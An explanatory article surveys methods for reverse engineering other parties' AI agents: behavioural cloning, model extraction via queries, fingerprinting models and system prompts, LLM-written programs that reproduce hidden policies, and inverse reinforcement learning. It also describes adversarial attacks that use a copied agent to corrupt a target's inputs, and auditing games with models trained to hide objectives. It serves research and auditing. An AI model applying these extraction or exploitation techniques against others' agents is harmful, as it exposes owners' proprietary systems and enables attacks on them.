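# Reverse engineering rivals' and adversaries' AI agents: methods, strategic uses and controls

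## What it means to reverse engineer another party's AI agent

Reverse engineering an AI agent means working out, from the outside, how somebody else's agent makes its choices. The agent may belong to a competitor, a trading partner or an enemy, and its owner has usually not offered to explain it. The practice draws on two older ones. Firms have long taken rivals' products apart, as armies have with captured equipment, and game theorists and programmers have built mathematical models of other players. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) trace this modelling work from "fictitious play" in 1951, where each player expects the other to keep making each move about as often as before, through chess (the source of the term "opponent modelling") to poker and automated negotiation. Cao, Xu and colleagues recount in *SOM* (2026) how agents built on language models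 became part of this work with Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy by predicting what the other players believed and intended.

A 2011 case shows most of what reverse engineering another party's agent involves. Two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using software to price *The Making of a Fly*, a book on developmental biology, and the price climbed to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the listings and explained the cause in a blog post, which The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) summarises. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268, a rate that takes a $135 book past $23 million in 51 days. When profnath's price later dropped to $106.23, the rule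 Eisen had inferred for bordeebook implied a price of $134.97, which is what bordeebook then charged.

It was harder to explain why bordeebook would want to charge more than profnath. Eisen's preferred explanation, quoted in Hern's *Robo-pricing gone wrong* (2012), was that bordeebook did not own the book. It had a better customer rating, so it could list a copy, wait for an order, buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. This fits the prices but is still a guess.

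Commercial agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models negotiated on behalf of 69 of the company's employees without human intervention and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. If two firms' agents dealt with each other every day in a market like that, each firm would have reason to study the other's agent.

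### The parts of an agent

Here, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions toward a goal. Bordeebook's pricing program only just meets this definition. The agent under study is the target, and whoever studies it is the observer.

An agent's policy, or strategy, is the rule that maps each situation to an action. In the simplest version, it is a function $\pi: S \to A$ from situations to actions, so the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, and an observer only needs to see it act there once to know what it does. Cao and colleagues use a looser version, $\pi(a \mid h)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ after a history $h$ of the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. An observer must see the agent act many times to estimate these probabilities, and may never see the same history twice.

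A reward function describes numerically what an agent is trying to achieve. It assigns a number $R(s, a, s')$ to the step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ through action $a$, and a good policy collects a high total over time. Some agents have a reward function that their designers wrote down, but agents built on language models often don't, and in that case the reward function is the observer's own summary of what the behaviour seems to aim at.

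*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines such systems this way: "An agent is a model plus a harness." The harness is all the software around the language model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives it four necessary parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result; tools through which it can affect something; a way of managing what text the model sees; and controls that do not depend on the model following its instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness also carries the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model and normally hides from users. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes these as the instructions that set an agent's identity and constraints. In Anthropic's market, each agent's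 system prompt drew on an interview with its owner about asking prices and what the owner would pay, the information that the other side of the bargain would most like to have.

### What an observer may want to know

An observer may want to learn the target's strategy, objective, components or abilities. Evidence about one of these can be poor evidence about the others.

Eisen recovered strategies, which consisted of two multipliers and the order in which the programs applied them. A coarser model is often enough. Albrecht and Stone define a model as any function that takes some of the interaction history as input and returns a prediction about the other agent, and the prediction can be as rough as "aggressive" or "defensive". An observer who has prepared a good reply to each class only needs to identify the agent's class.

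The objective is the goal that the strategy serves. Estimating it from behaviour, in the form of a reward function, is called inverse reinforcement learning. Knowing the objective is useful when circumstances change. If profnath had sold its copy, bordeebook could have kept its listing up if it owned a copy too, but would have had nothing left to sell if, as Eisen guessed, it did not. An observer could not tell from the two multipliers which to expect.

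An agent's components are the model, the harness and the system prompt. Identifying the model or harness from traces of behaviour is called fingerprinting, and it is difficult because the components act together. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, point out that the model and its surroundings jointly produce the record of a coding agent's work, so the same model can behave differently in two harnesses. The system prompt affects behaviour too. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a pair, base model and system prompt, because developers rewrite prompts far more often than they retrain models.

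Abilities are what the target could do, including things it has not yet had occasion to do. Anthropic's experiment suggests what knowing them might be worth. Two of its four parallel markets randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Although this was a pilot among colleagues, a trader there would have learned more from finding out which model the other agent ran on than from finding out how aggressively it had been told to bargain.

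### Four kinds of access

How much of this an observer can learn depends on how close it can get to the target.

Passive observation means learning only from what the target does in normal operation. This was enough for Eisen because the rules were simple and the programs applied them daily in public. However, several rules can fit the same record. As long as bordeebook was profnath's cheapest rival, "0.9983 times bordeebook's price" and "0.9983 times the cheapest rival's price" would have produced identical figures. The same problem arose on a larger scale in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), an attempt to audit Amazon's product recommendations from collected inputs and outputs. Auditors who cannot query a system often train an imitation on such data and examine the imitation instead. In this case, many imitations performed about equally well but seemed to make decisions in different ways internally,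 so an audit of any one of them might have described a mechanism that Amazon does not use.

Active probing means creating situations designed to reveal how the target decides. A third bookseller could have distinguished the two rules with one listing, by pricing a copy below bordeebook's and watching whether profnath's program followed it down. A prober can act only through the channels the setting allows. This restriction is central to *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models can rebuild hidden game-playing programs. Its observers cannot place the target in a chosen position and can only write opponents whose play might steer it there. Real targets may also notice the probing and change their behaviour, unlike the fixed programs in *RevengeBench*.

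Query access is the ability to send the target inputs of one's own choice and read its outputs, as any paying customer of an online model can. In principle, this allows an observer to rebuild the target's whole input-output behaviour. Using a model's answers to build a full or partial copy of it is called model extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows that an exact copy is impossible for the common type of network it studies. Multiplying everything that flows into one of the network's artificial neurons by a positive number, and dividing everything that flows out by the same number, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from any set of answers which version the owner has. Queries can at most identify a family of networks with the same behaviour.

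Even that can be infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and finding the exceptions takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take and the network is $3k$ neurons wide. For 8-bit image data $p$ is 256, so a network only 30 neurons wide can require about $10^{24}$ queries. They built these networks to be difficult, and in the same paper they recover the weights of more ordinary two-layer networks from queries alone, up to the ambiguity just described. Still, a copy that agrees with the target on every input tried may miss a behaviour that almost never appears.

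Possessing the hardware or files removes that limit. An observer with the files can read the weights (the numbers set by training), the harness code and the system prompt. An observer with only the device, such as a captured drone, can measure it while it runs. Jagielski and colleagues cite a case in which researchers recovered a working equivalent of a network from the power consumption of the chip running it. According to *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), most published research on such measurements of embedded networks aims to extract the model.

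Someone who has a model's weights may still not understand them, because weights cannot simply be read, so researchers develop and test tools for interpreting models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes "auditing games" in which researchers train a model to conceal an objective or a piece of secret knowledge, then measure how much such a tool helps an auditor uncover it.

An observer often has different access to different parts of an agent. Someone who runs a coding agent on a laptop typically has the harness itself, because it runs on that machine, but can at most query the model, which runs on a remote server.

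### Predicting, exploiting and copying

What counts as a good enough reconstruction depends on what the observer means to do with it. Jagielski and colleagues separate two measures that are easy to run together. Write $O$ for the target, $\hat{O}$ for the reconstruction, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct answer to it. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = y].$$

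A reconstruction's fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, mistakes included, while its accuracy is how often it is right. The two can differ when the target is imperfect. If the target is right on 90% of inputs, a reconstruction that is right on 95% can agree with it on at most 95%.

A reconstruction used to predict an agent's behavior needs to match the agent only in the situations it will face. Eisen's rule for bordeebook predicted the next price to the cent, regardless of what else the program might have contained.

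Exploiting the target means choosing one's own actions to take advantage of how it decides, especially its mistakes. Chess programs traditionally assumed an opponent that never errs, but Albrecht and Stone describe how researchers came to see that a program could do better by using knowledge of a real opponent's limitations. The reconstruction has to be accurate around the target's weak spot but can be poor elsewhere. This requires less accuracy overall than a full copy, but it can be harder to achieve because the weak spot may lie in situations that ordinary play seldom reaches. For example, an attacker who wants to craft inputs that fool an image classifier needs a copy that makes the same errors as the original on slightly altered images, which everyday data will not contain. Rahmani and colleagues found that even imperfect reconstructions helped language models write better counter-strategies.

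A firm that wants to copy a rival's abilities for its own product, perhaps by training a model on the rival's outputs (distillation), needs accuracy on the task and would rather not reproduce the rival's errors. A bookseller copying bordeebook's program, for example, would not want to copy its lack of a price ceiling. Jagielski and colleagues call the motive behind copying theft, and contrast it with reconnaissance, where the attacker extracts a model to prepare another attack on it. They rank task accuracy as the easiest goal of extraction, since the copy need not match the target's mistakes. A copy may therefore be good enough to sell but of little use for predicting the original's mistakes, while a crude model that reliably predicts one mistake may be worthless as a product.

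### Why the methods are dual-use

A technique is dual-use when it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Most methods in this field are dual-use because the steps are the same whoever carries them out.

The clearest legitimate use is auditing. Wang and colleagues designed their fingerprinting method so that customers could check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. Another use is coordination between agents that share no communication protocol, such as vehicles from different makers on one road, which have to predict what the others will do. A third is attributing attacks. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* tries to match two conversations to one hidden configuration, which could help an investigator link separate frauds to the same operator.

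Rahmani and colleagues write in their paper's broader-impact statement that techniques for producing readable models of an opponent, intended for research on coordination, "could also be used to reverse-engineer proprietary decision systems". They add that extending the techniques beyond programs might allow hidden processes to be inferred from human behaviour. Their precautions were to use only synthetic game policies as targets and to release the material under terms that discourage adversarial use, and they accept that broader applications would need further safeguards. Using synthetic targets keeps the benchmark from revealing any company's secrets, but it does less to prevent misuse of the method, which requires nothing from the target's owner beyond an agent whose actions others can observe.

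## Recovering an agent's strategy by watching and testing it

Eisen could work out bordeebook's rule with a calculator because it was a single multiplication. A calculator isn't enough to recover the strategy of a game-playing program several hundred lines long, or of a neural network that learned by trial and error. For these, an observer needs a method for turning a record of behaviour into a working model. Older methods train a second network to imitate the recorded behaviour, while newer ones have a language model write a program that reproduces it.

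### Learning to imitate the record

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The observer collects the states the target faced ("state" is the technical word for a situation) and the actions it took in them, $(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_N, a_N)$, and trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ to reproduce them. The policy is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest loss:

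$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

A pair adds more to the sum when the network gave the target's actual move a lower probability. It adds 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 at a probability of 0.1.

The method's weakness is that it treats moves as independent, although each move affects which state comes next. A careful driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so a network trained to imitate one learns mostly from those states. If the copy drifts towards the kerb, it enters states the data didn't cover, steers badly and drifts further. Suppose a copy gets 1% of its moves wrong in familiar states and, in the worst case, gets every move wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 moves, it will average about 37 wrong moves, compared with one if its mistakes did not affect later moves.

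How badly errors compound depends on the kind of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when actions are discrete, like moves in a board game. It credits *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) with showing that the logarithmic loss described above can keep performance from getting worse as runs get longer. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system.

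A classic remedy is to run the copy and query the original for the action it would take in each state the copy reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced this method, called DAgger, which beat earlier approaches at learning to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. An observer can use it on someone else's agent only with enough access to put the agent in those states.

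Compounding errors matter most to an observer who wants a copy that can act on its own. An observer who only wants to predict the target's next move can start from the real state each time, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. Errors also compound when the observer predicts many moves ahead.

### Early attacks on trained agents

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used imitation to attack three agents that played Cart-Pole, each trained with a different algorithm. Cart-Pole is a standard exercise in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of play without interfering, trained a copy of each agent, and looked for small changes to the input that would make the copy choose a different action. Then they tried the same changes on the original. With 5,000 observations,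 between 156 and 175 changes per 500-step episode also worked on the original. With 1,000 observations, between 3 and 75 did, depending on the target.

A second attack used the copy to decide when to corrupt the target's view of the game. Six to eleven corruptions per episode were enough to make the target lose nearly its whole score, and for this attack a copy made from 1,000 observations did almost as well as one made from 5,000. A crude copy seems to be enough to identify the moments that matter, even when it predicts the original's exact responses poorly. But the experiment assumed that every corruption would have its intended effect. The attacker also had access to the target's rewards and a replica of the environment to train in, and a real observer may have neither.

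In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) aimed to copy an agent in full, first identifying the algorithm used to train it. They trained 250 agents per game with five common algorithms, then trained a classifier to identify an agent's algorithm from a sequence of up to 200 actions. On Cart-Pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, but only 54% of the time for one algorithm. The attacker then trains a copy with the algorithm the classifier predicted. The copy plays the game while a second network learns to distinguish its play from the target's, and the copy improves until the difference is small.

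For one of the algorithms, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the target's on 97% of states. Chen and colleagues also trained a new agent with the same algorithm but without imitation, and it behaved quite differently. This control indicates that the match came from the record, rather than from the game having only one sensible way to play it. Identifying the algorithm also mattered, since copies trained with the wrong one rarely reached the target's score. Making a copy took about as much computation as training an agent from scratch.

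Chen and colleagues also copied agents that contained a watermark, a planted set of responses to states that never occur in normal play. An owner can use a watermark to prove that a copy is stolen. The copies played as well as the originals but did not have the watermark, so owners could not use it to prove theft. The result also means that an observer can't rely on a copy that plays well to match the target outside ordinary play.

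These two papers are now mostly of historical interest. Cart-Pole has two actions, and Pong, the other game in the 2020 paper, has six. A copied network is as hard to interpret as the original, so an observer who obtains one can run it but cannot say what rule it follows.

### Writing the strategy as a program

A model of an agent is easier to inspect when it is written as a program. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go", which an observer can write down without working out what the agent believes or wants. In their method, ROTE, a language model reads a short record of what an agent saw and did, then generates Python programs that would explain it (30 in the main experiments).

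ROTE then weights each candidate program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the observed history $h$:

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda).$$

Here $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the agent's observation and action at step $i$. The term $p(\lambda)$ is the program's starting weight, which ROTE bases on the probability the language model assigned to the program's text when generating it. Each program predicts one definite action, so ROTE allows for noise by giving that action probability $1-\varepsilon$ and dividing $\varepsilon$ evenly among the others. With six possible actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a matching move multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.02, a ratio of 45. If two programs had equal starting weights, one that matched 19 of 20 moves would therefore outweigh one that matched 17 by $45^2$, or about 2,000 to one. To predict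 the next move, ROTE runs the programs and takes a weighted vote.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten hand-written scripts in a small grid world, on people playing in the same world, and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. When predicting several moves ahead, the best version of ROTE was right 52% of the time for the scripts and 33% for the people. For the household agents, it correctly predicted which of 19 tools the agent would use next 54% of the time. Asking a language model directly for the next action was right at most 34%, 18% and 33% of the time, respectively. ROTE also beat behavioural cloning in all three settings. The programs it inferred from an agent in one grid still predicted that agent in a new grid, less accurately than in the original but better than any rival method.

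People did not predict the scripted agents significantly better than ROTE did, even though they had first watched three other runs of each agent. This does not show that the two were equally good. When the players were human, people were much better than ROTE at anticipating purposeful tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The language models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones might narrow that gap.

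A readable explanation can also be wrong. In one example from the paper's appendix, the language model described an agent following a fixed patrol as exploring more or less at random. An observer who believed this would have stopped looking for the patrol route.

### Rebuilding hidden programs

ROTE bases its predictions on many candidate programs. RevengeBench, by Rahmani and colleagues, sets the harder task of writing one complete program that plays like a hidden one. They collected almost 15,000 programs that language models had written for *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models compete by revising their code from round to round. After discarding broken programs and near-duplicates, they kept 40 for each of five games, rated them in tournaments, and made the top 15 in each game the targets. These 75 hidden policies are between 29 and 443 lines long. Twelve language models acted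 as observers.

An observer starts with a simple working program and has five rounds to improve it. In each round, the target plays 20 opponents and the observer receives the logs. The benchmark also runs the observer's current program on the states the target faced and lists every mismatch, with the state, the program's choice and the target's choice. The observer then has 30 steps to read logs, run analyses and edit its code. It can also write up to five opponents as probes, have the target play them, and use the results within the same round.

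One of GPT-5's runs on BattleSnake, where each player steers a snake around a grid, illustrates the loop. GPT-5 first guessed that the target chased food. In one mismatch, the target went up when this guess implied it would go left, so GPT-5 looked for states in which both moves led closer to food. It concluded that the target rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves when there is a tie.

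The score depends on an action distance, which runs from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different ones. Each game needs its own version:

| Game | What one action contains | Distance between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if the same, 1 if not |
| Halite | Commands for the cells a player owns | Share of commanded cells where the two differ |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 if only one folds; otherwise the gap in chips committed, on a logarithmic scale |
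| RoboCode | Five continuous controls for a tank | Average gap across the controls, each relative to its range |
| RobotRumble | A move or an attack for each robot | Per robot: 0.5 for the right type in the wrong direction, 1 for the wrong type |

The graded distances are smaller for near misses. When the target raises 100, a poker player with 1,000 chips who raises 90 is 0.015 away from the target, while one who folds is 1 away.

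Averaging this distance over the target's moves gives $D$. If $D_0$ is the starter program's average and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest average the observer reaches in any round, the reduction is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}.$$

Suppose the starter program picks the wrong direction in 60% of BattleSnake positions, so that $D_0 = 0.60$, and the observer's five versions score 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.18. Then $\Delta = 1 - 0.15/0.60 = 0.75$, and the observer has closed 75% of the gap. The fourth version is worse than the third, and such setbacks were common in practice. Depending on the model, the last version was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of targets.

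All the states in the benchmark come from games the target played, so it does not test how a reconstruction performs in states that its own mistakes would lead to. A program with a high $\Delta$ predicts the target well but might not be able to stand in for it.

### How much the models recovered

When every model used the same basic harness, $\Delta$ ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. GPT-5's average distance on BattleSnake was 0.15, meaning it predicted about 85% of the target's moves. The strongest models reproduced a few of the 75 targets almost exactly, but at most 7. Poker was the easiest game, with most models scoring over 60%. Scores varied most on RobotRumble, from 5% to 72%.

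These reconstructions were cheap. GPT-5.5 cost $7 to $13 per target, and several mid-range models cost $1 to $3. Gemma 4 31B, whose weights are public, closed 51% of the gap for six cents. In practice, the data may be harder to get than the computing power, because every run supplied 100 recorded games with complete states and actions, and few companies would give a rival that much.

Rahmani and colleagues found no meaningful link between how well a target played and how hard it was to reconstruct (a rank correlation of 0.10). This suggests that an owner can't make an agent harder to reconstruct just by making it play better. However, all the targets came from the top 15 of 40 in their game and had similar ratings, so the study could have missed a link that exists across the full range.

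Rahmani and colleagues compared four models with and without probing. Probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but it improved action distance by only 0.013 on average. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, at 0.052. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing on average. On BattleSnake, GPT-5.4-mini did considerably worse with probing (0.32) than without it (0.21).

The quality of the probes probably explains part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that avoided walls and survived a long time, so the target faced a greater variety of positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still. Weaker models also wrote more probes that failed to run, which used up the budget without producing information.

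Some of the differences may be luck, since most models had only one run per target. Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every target and measured how consistently the runs agreed on which targets were harder, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.85 for poker and 0.81 for BattleSnake, but 0.41 for RoboCode, 0.19 for RobotRumble and 0.07 for Halite. On a single Halite target, the final distance typically varied by about 0.2 between runs. If DeepSeek's runs vary as much, the difference between two averages over 15 targets is uncertain by roughly 0.075, only slightly less than DeepSeek's 0.087 gain from probing in Halite. Its gain in poker, where runs are much more consistent, is better evidence that probing helped.

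Changing the harness and letting the model reason for longer made a clearer difference. GPT-5.5's average distance was 0.15 in the basic harness at low reasoning effort. It fell to 0.12 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and to 0.08 when the reasoning effort in Codex was also raised. That last setup closed 83% of the gap, well above the best score in the main comparison. Results from one simple harness therefore understate what a well-equipped observer can do, and stronger models have come out since.

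Revising a program over several rounds also worked better than choosing among independent attempts. Rahmani and colleagues tried a method modelled on ROTE, in which a model wrote five programs from one round of observations and kept the one that fitted best. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this method and 0.15 with the full loop. ROTE itself uses more candidates and combines their predictions, so this was not an exact test of it.

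### Does a reconstruction help win games?

To measure how much these imperfect reconstructions helped in play, Rahmani and colleagues had five language models write programs to play against 20 of the targets, five from each game except poker. Each challenger played five rounds of 30 games and could revise its program after seeing each round's results. In the "blind" condition, it knew only the rules. In the second, it also had the code an observer had recovered, and in the third, it had the target's true source code.

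The paper reports 540 of these tournament runs in its main text and 720 in its appendix. Both sections give a total of roughly 81,000 games, which matches 540 runs at 150 games each. Testing all combinations of five challengers, three conditions and 20 targets three times would take 900 runs, so neither count is a complete set.

All five challengers had their lowest average win rate when playing blind, a higher one with the recovered code and their highest with the true source, so a better reconstruction would have helped them more. The experiment does not show how much an average reconstruction helps, because the 20 targets were the ones that observers had reconstructed best. Challengers were also told to write a robust program first and then use the opponent's code to refine it. A challenger that set out to exploit one fixed opponent might have gained more.

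Weaker challengers benefited most from having the opponent's true source code. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to how much each model learned without the code over the five rounds. In the first round, GPT-5 did much better with the code than without it, but this advantage shrank towards zero as the version without the code learned from its results, so the code mainly saved GPT-5 time. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast barely improved without the code, so having it remained an advantage.

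The paper also offers a statistical argument, which is less convincing than the pattern over the rounds. Each challenger tended to gain more from recovered code against targets it had done badly against when blind, with correlations between blind win rate and gain of −0.43 to −0.66. But the gain is the informed win rate minus the blind one, so bad luck in the blind games makes the gain look bigger. If the two win rates were unrelated and had the same spread, the correlation would be −0.71, stronger than any of these. A challenger that already wins 95% of its blind games can also gain at most five percentage points.

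All of these targets were fixed and did not learn between games or try to hide what they were doing, though a rival's agent might do either.

### Different programs, same behaviour

Even when a target is fixed and open, several explanations may fit its behavior, as they did with profnath's pricing rule. For example, two BattleSnake programs might both avoid unsafe moves and go for the nearest food, but only one attacks when a shorter snake is trapped in a corner. If that situation has not yet occurred in any recorded game, the records fit both programs.

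Under ROTE's formula, a longer record of the same kind does not help the observer choose between two programs that make the same predictions in every state observed so far. Each new observation in those states multiplies both programs' weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights stays at its starting value, $p(\lambda_1)/p(\lambda_2)$. The observer's preference between the programs therefore reflects only how likely the language model was to write each one, and contains no information about the target.

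Two programs that would act identically in every possible state are the same strategy in different code, so an observer who wants predictions can use either one. Rahmani and colleagues accept that the code an observer recovers may be only one of a set of equivalent programs. The danger arises when two programs differ only in states nobody has seen, because the observations fit both.

This danger barely shows up in average scores. Suppose the trapped-snake position comes up once in 200 moves, and the reconstruction gets every move right except that one. Its average distance is 0.005. With a starter program at 0.60, $\Delta$ is over 99%, and an observer might reasonably call the target solved. The observer would then lose to the attack every time it let its own snake get trapped.

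Probing can help if the observer knows which states to test. An observer with several candidate programs can search for states in which they disagree and try to steer the target into one. ROTE keeps several candidates but relies on observation alone, while RevengeBench allows probes but has the observer submit a single program. Combining the two approaches seems an obvious next step, though it would still miss any behaviour that none of the candidates includes.

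The problem is likely to be worse for agents that run on language models. RevengeBench's targets were programs of a few hundred lines at most, so a short, exact answer existed for the observer to find. A language model's choices can depend on anything in the text it has read, and there may be no short program that reproduces them. Of these tests, only ROTE's household experiment had language-model agents as targets. ROTE correctly predicted an agent's next tool a little over half the time, and did not try to predict what the agent would use the tool on.

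## Inferring what an agent is trying to achieve

An agent's goal may be simple enough to write in one line even when no short program reproduces its choices. The goal may also stay the same when the strategy changes. Suppose a rival's delivery robot always reaches its customer by way of a charging station. A copy of its strategy would still go to the station first if the road from the station to the customer closed. An observer who knew that the robot earns points for deliveries could work out that it would take the direct road instead.

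Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for estimating such a goal from behaviour.

### From behaviour to a reward function

The method starts from the same record of states and actions that imitation uses. The observer then describes the environment, including where each action leads and how much the target discounts the future. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one point of reward received a step later. Next, the observer assumes a behavioural model, which relates the target's reward function to its actions. Finally, the observer searches for a reward function that would have produced the recorded behaviour under this model.

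The simplest behavioural model has the target always take the best action, so a single slip can rule out the true reward function. Most methods therefore allow for mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common maximum-entropy model, in which the target chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}.$$

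Here $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the target can expect after taking $a$, plus a bonus for keeping its later choices random. $\alpha$ sets the size of that bonus, and so how random the target's choices are. The Boltzmann model uses the same formula but leaves the bonus out of $Q$.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering from the station. The direct road is rough and sometimes damages the parcel, so a delivery that way is worth 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the station route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at the depot. If $\alpha = 1$, the odds in favour of the station route are $e^{9-6}$, or about 20 to 1, and the robot takes the direct road on about 5% of trips.

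An observer runs this calculation backwards. If 95 of 100 trips go through the station, the gap in value between the routes is $\ln(95/5)$, or about 2.9 points. The robot's occasional mistakes show how strongly it prefers one route. But if $\alpha$ is 2 rather than 1, the same record implies a gap of 5.9, so a careless agent with strong preferences can behave identically to a careful one with weak preferences.

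The recovered reward function is often a neural network, which is as hard to read as a copied policy. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the reward function as code, keeping and revising the versions that best explain the recorded behaviour. The paper tests this method on simulated robots, a grid world and tasks on an Android phone. An observer can read the code to inspect the inferred goal, but several quite different goals may still fit the same behaviour.

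### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Researchers can exclude that case easily enough. A more troublesome one, called potential shaping, starts with any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state and adds a term to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the robot, let $\Phi$ be 10 at the station and 0 elsewhere.

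| Step | True reward $R$ | Added term | New reward $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer, direct | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Depot to station | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Station to customer | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Under $R'$, the station route is worth $9 + 0.9 \times 0 = 9$ and the direct road is worth 6, as before. But under $R$ the robot's goal is delivering parcels, whereas under $R'$ its goal seems to be visiting the charging station.

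This kind of addition never changes the best policy, because the added terms cancel along any route. Each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the next step, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every route from the starting state $s_0$. The probabilities in the maximum-entropy model don't change either, so watching the robot's mistakes does not help tell the rewards apart.

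Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is harmless when the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from, but that the reward is not guaranteed to predict behavior well in other environments. Suppose the road beyond the station closes, so that a robot that goes there has to stay. Under $R$, going to the station is now worth 0, so the robot takes the direct road. It does the same under $R'$, but only because $R'$ also subtracts 1 point for each step spent waiting at the station, which eventually cancels the 9 points for getting there. The observer has never seen the robot wait, so the record contains no evidence of this penalty. An observer who leaves it out will wrongly predict that the robot still goes to the station.

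Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards. If the owner makes the robot more impatient by setting $\gamma = 0.5$, the station route is worth 5 under $R$ and the robot switches to the direct road. Under the $R'$ in the table, the station route is still worth 9.

Watching the same target in several environments reduces the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, then studies which environments an observer should choose. Its method first goes through the available environments in turn, then picks whichever one would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain.

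They tested versions of this method on sets of ten small, randomly generated environments. After 100 recorded runs, each method acted in 1,000 environments it had not seen. The table gives the reward lost in the worst of these, multiplied by 100, so a score of 0 would mean the method did as well as the target.

| What the observer learned | Training environments differ evenly | Training environments differ unevenly |
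|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy, several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inferred reward, environments taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred reward, environments chosen by the method from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse than a copy of the policy, so the usual argument for inferring objectives fails if the observer has seen the target in only one setting. In the first column, most of the improvement came from using several environments, since copying the policy from them did nearly as well as inferring a reward. Choosing which environments to use made a large difference only when some were much more informative than others.

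In a second test, with 100 small mazes, 20 runs in mazes chosen by the method worked as well as 100 runs in mazes taken in turn. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A target that cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it values all the other squares equally. However, an observer cannot run a rival's agent in whatever environment they choose, and the environments tested had at most 49 states.

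### When the observer is wrong about the target

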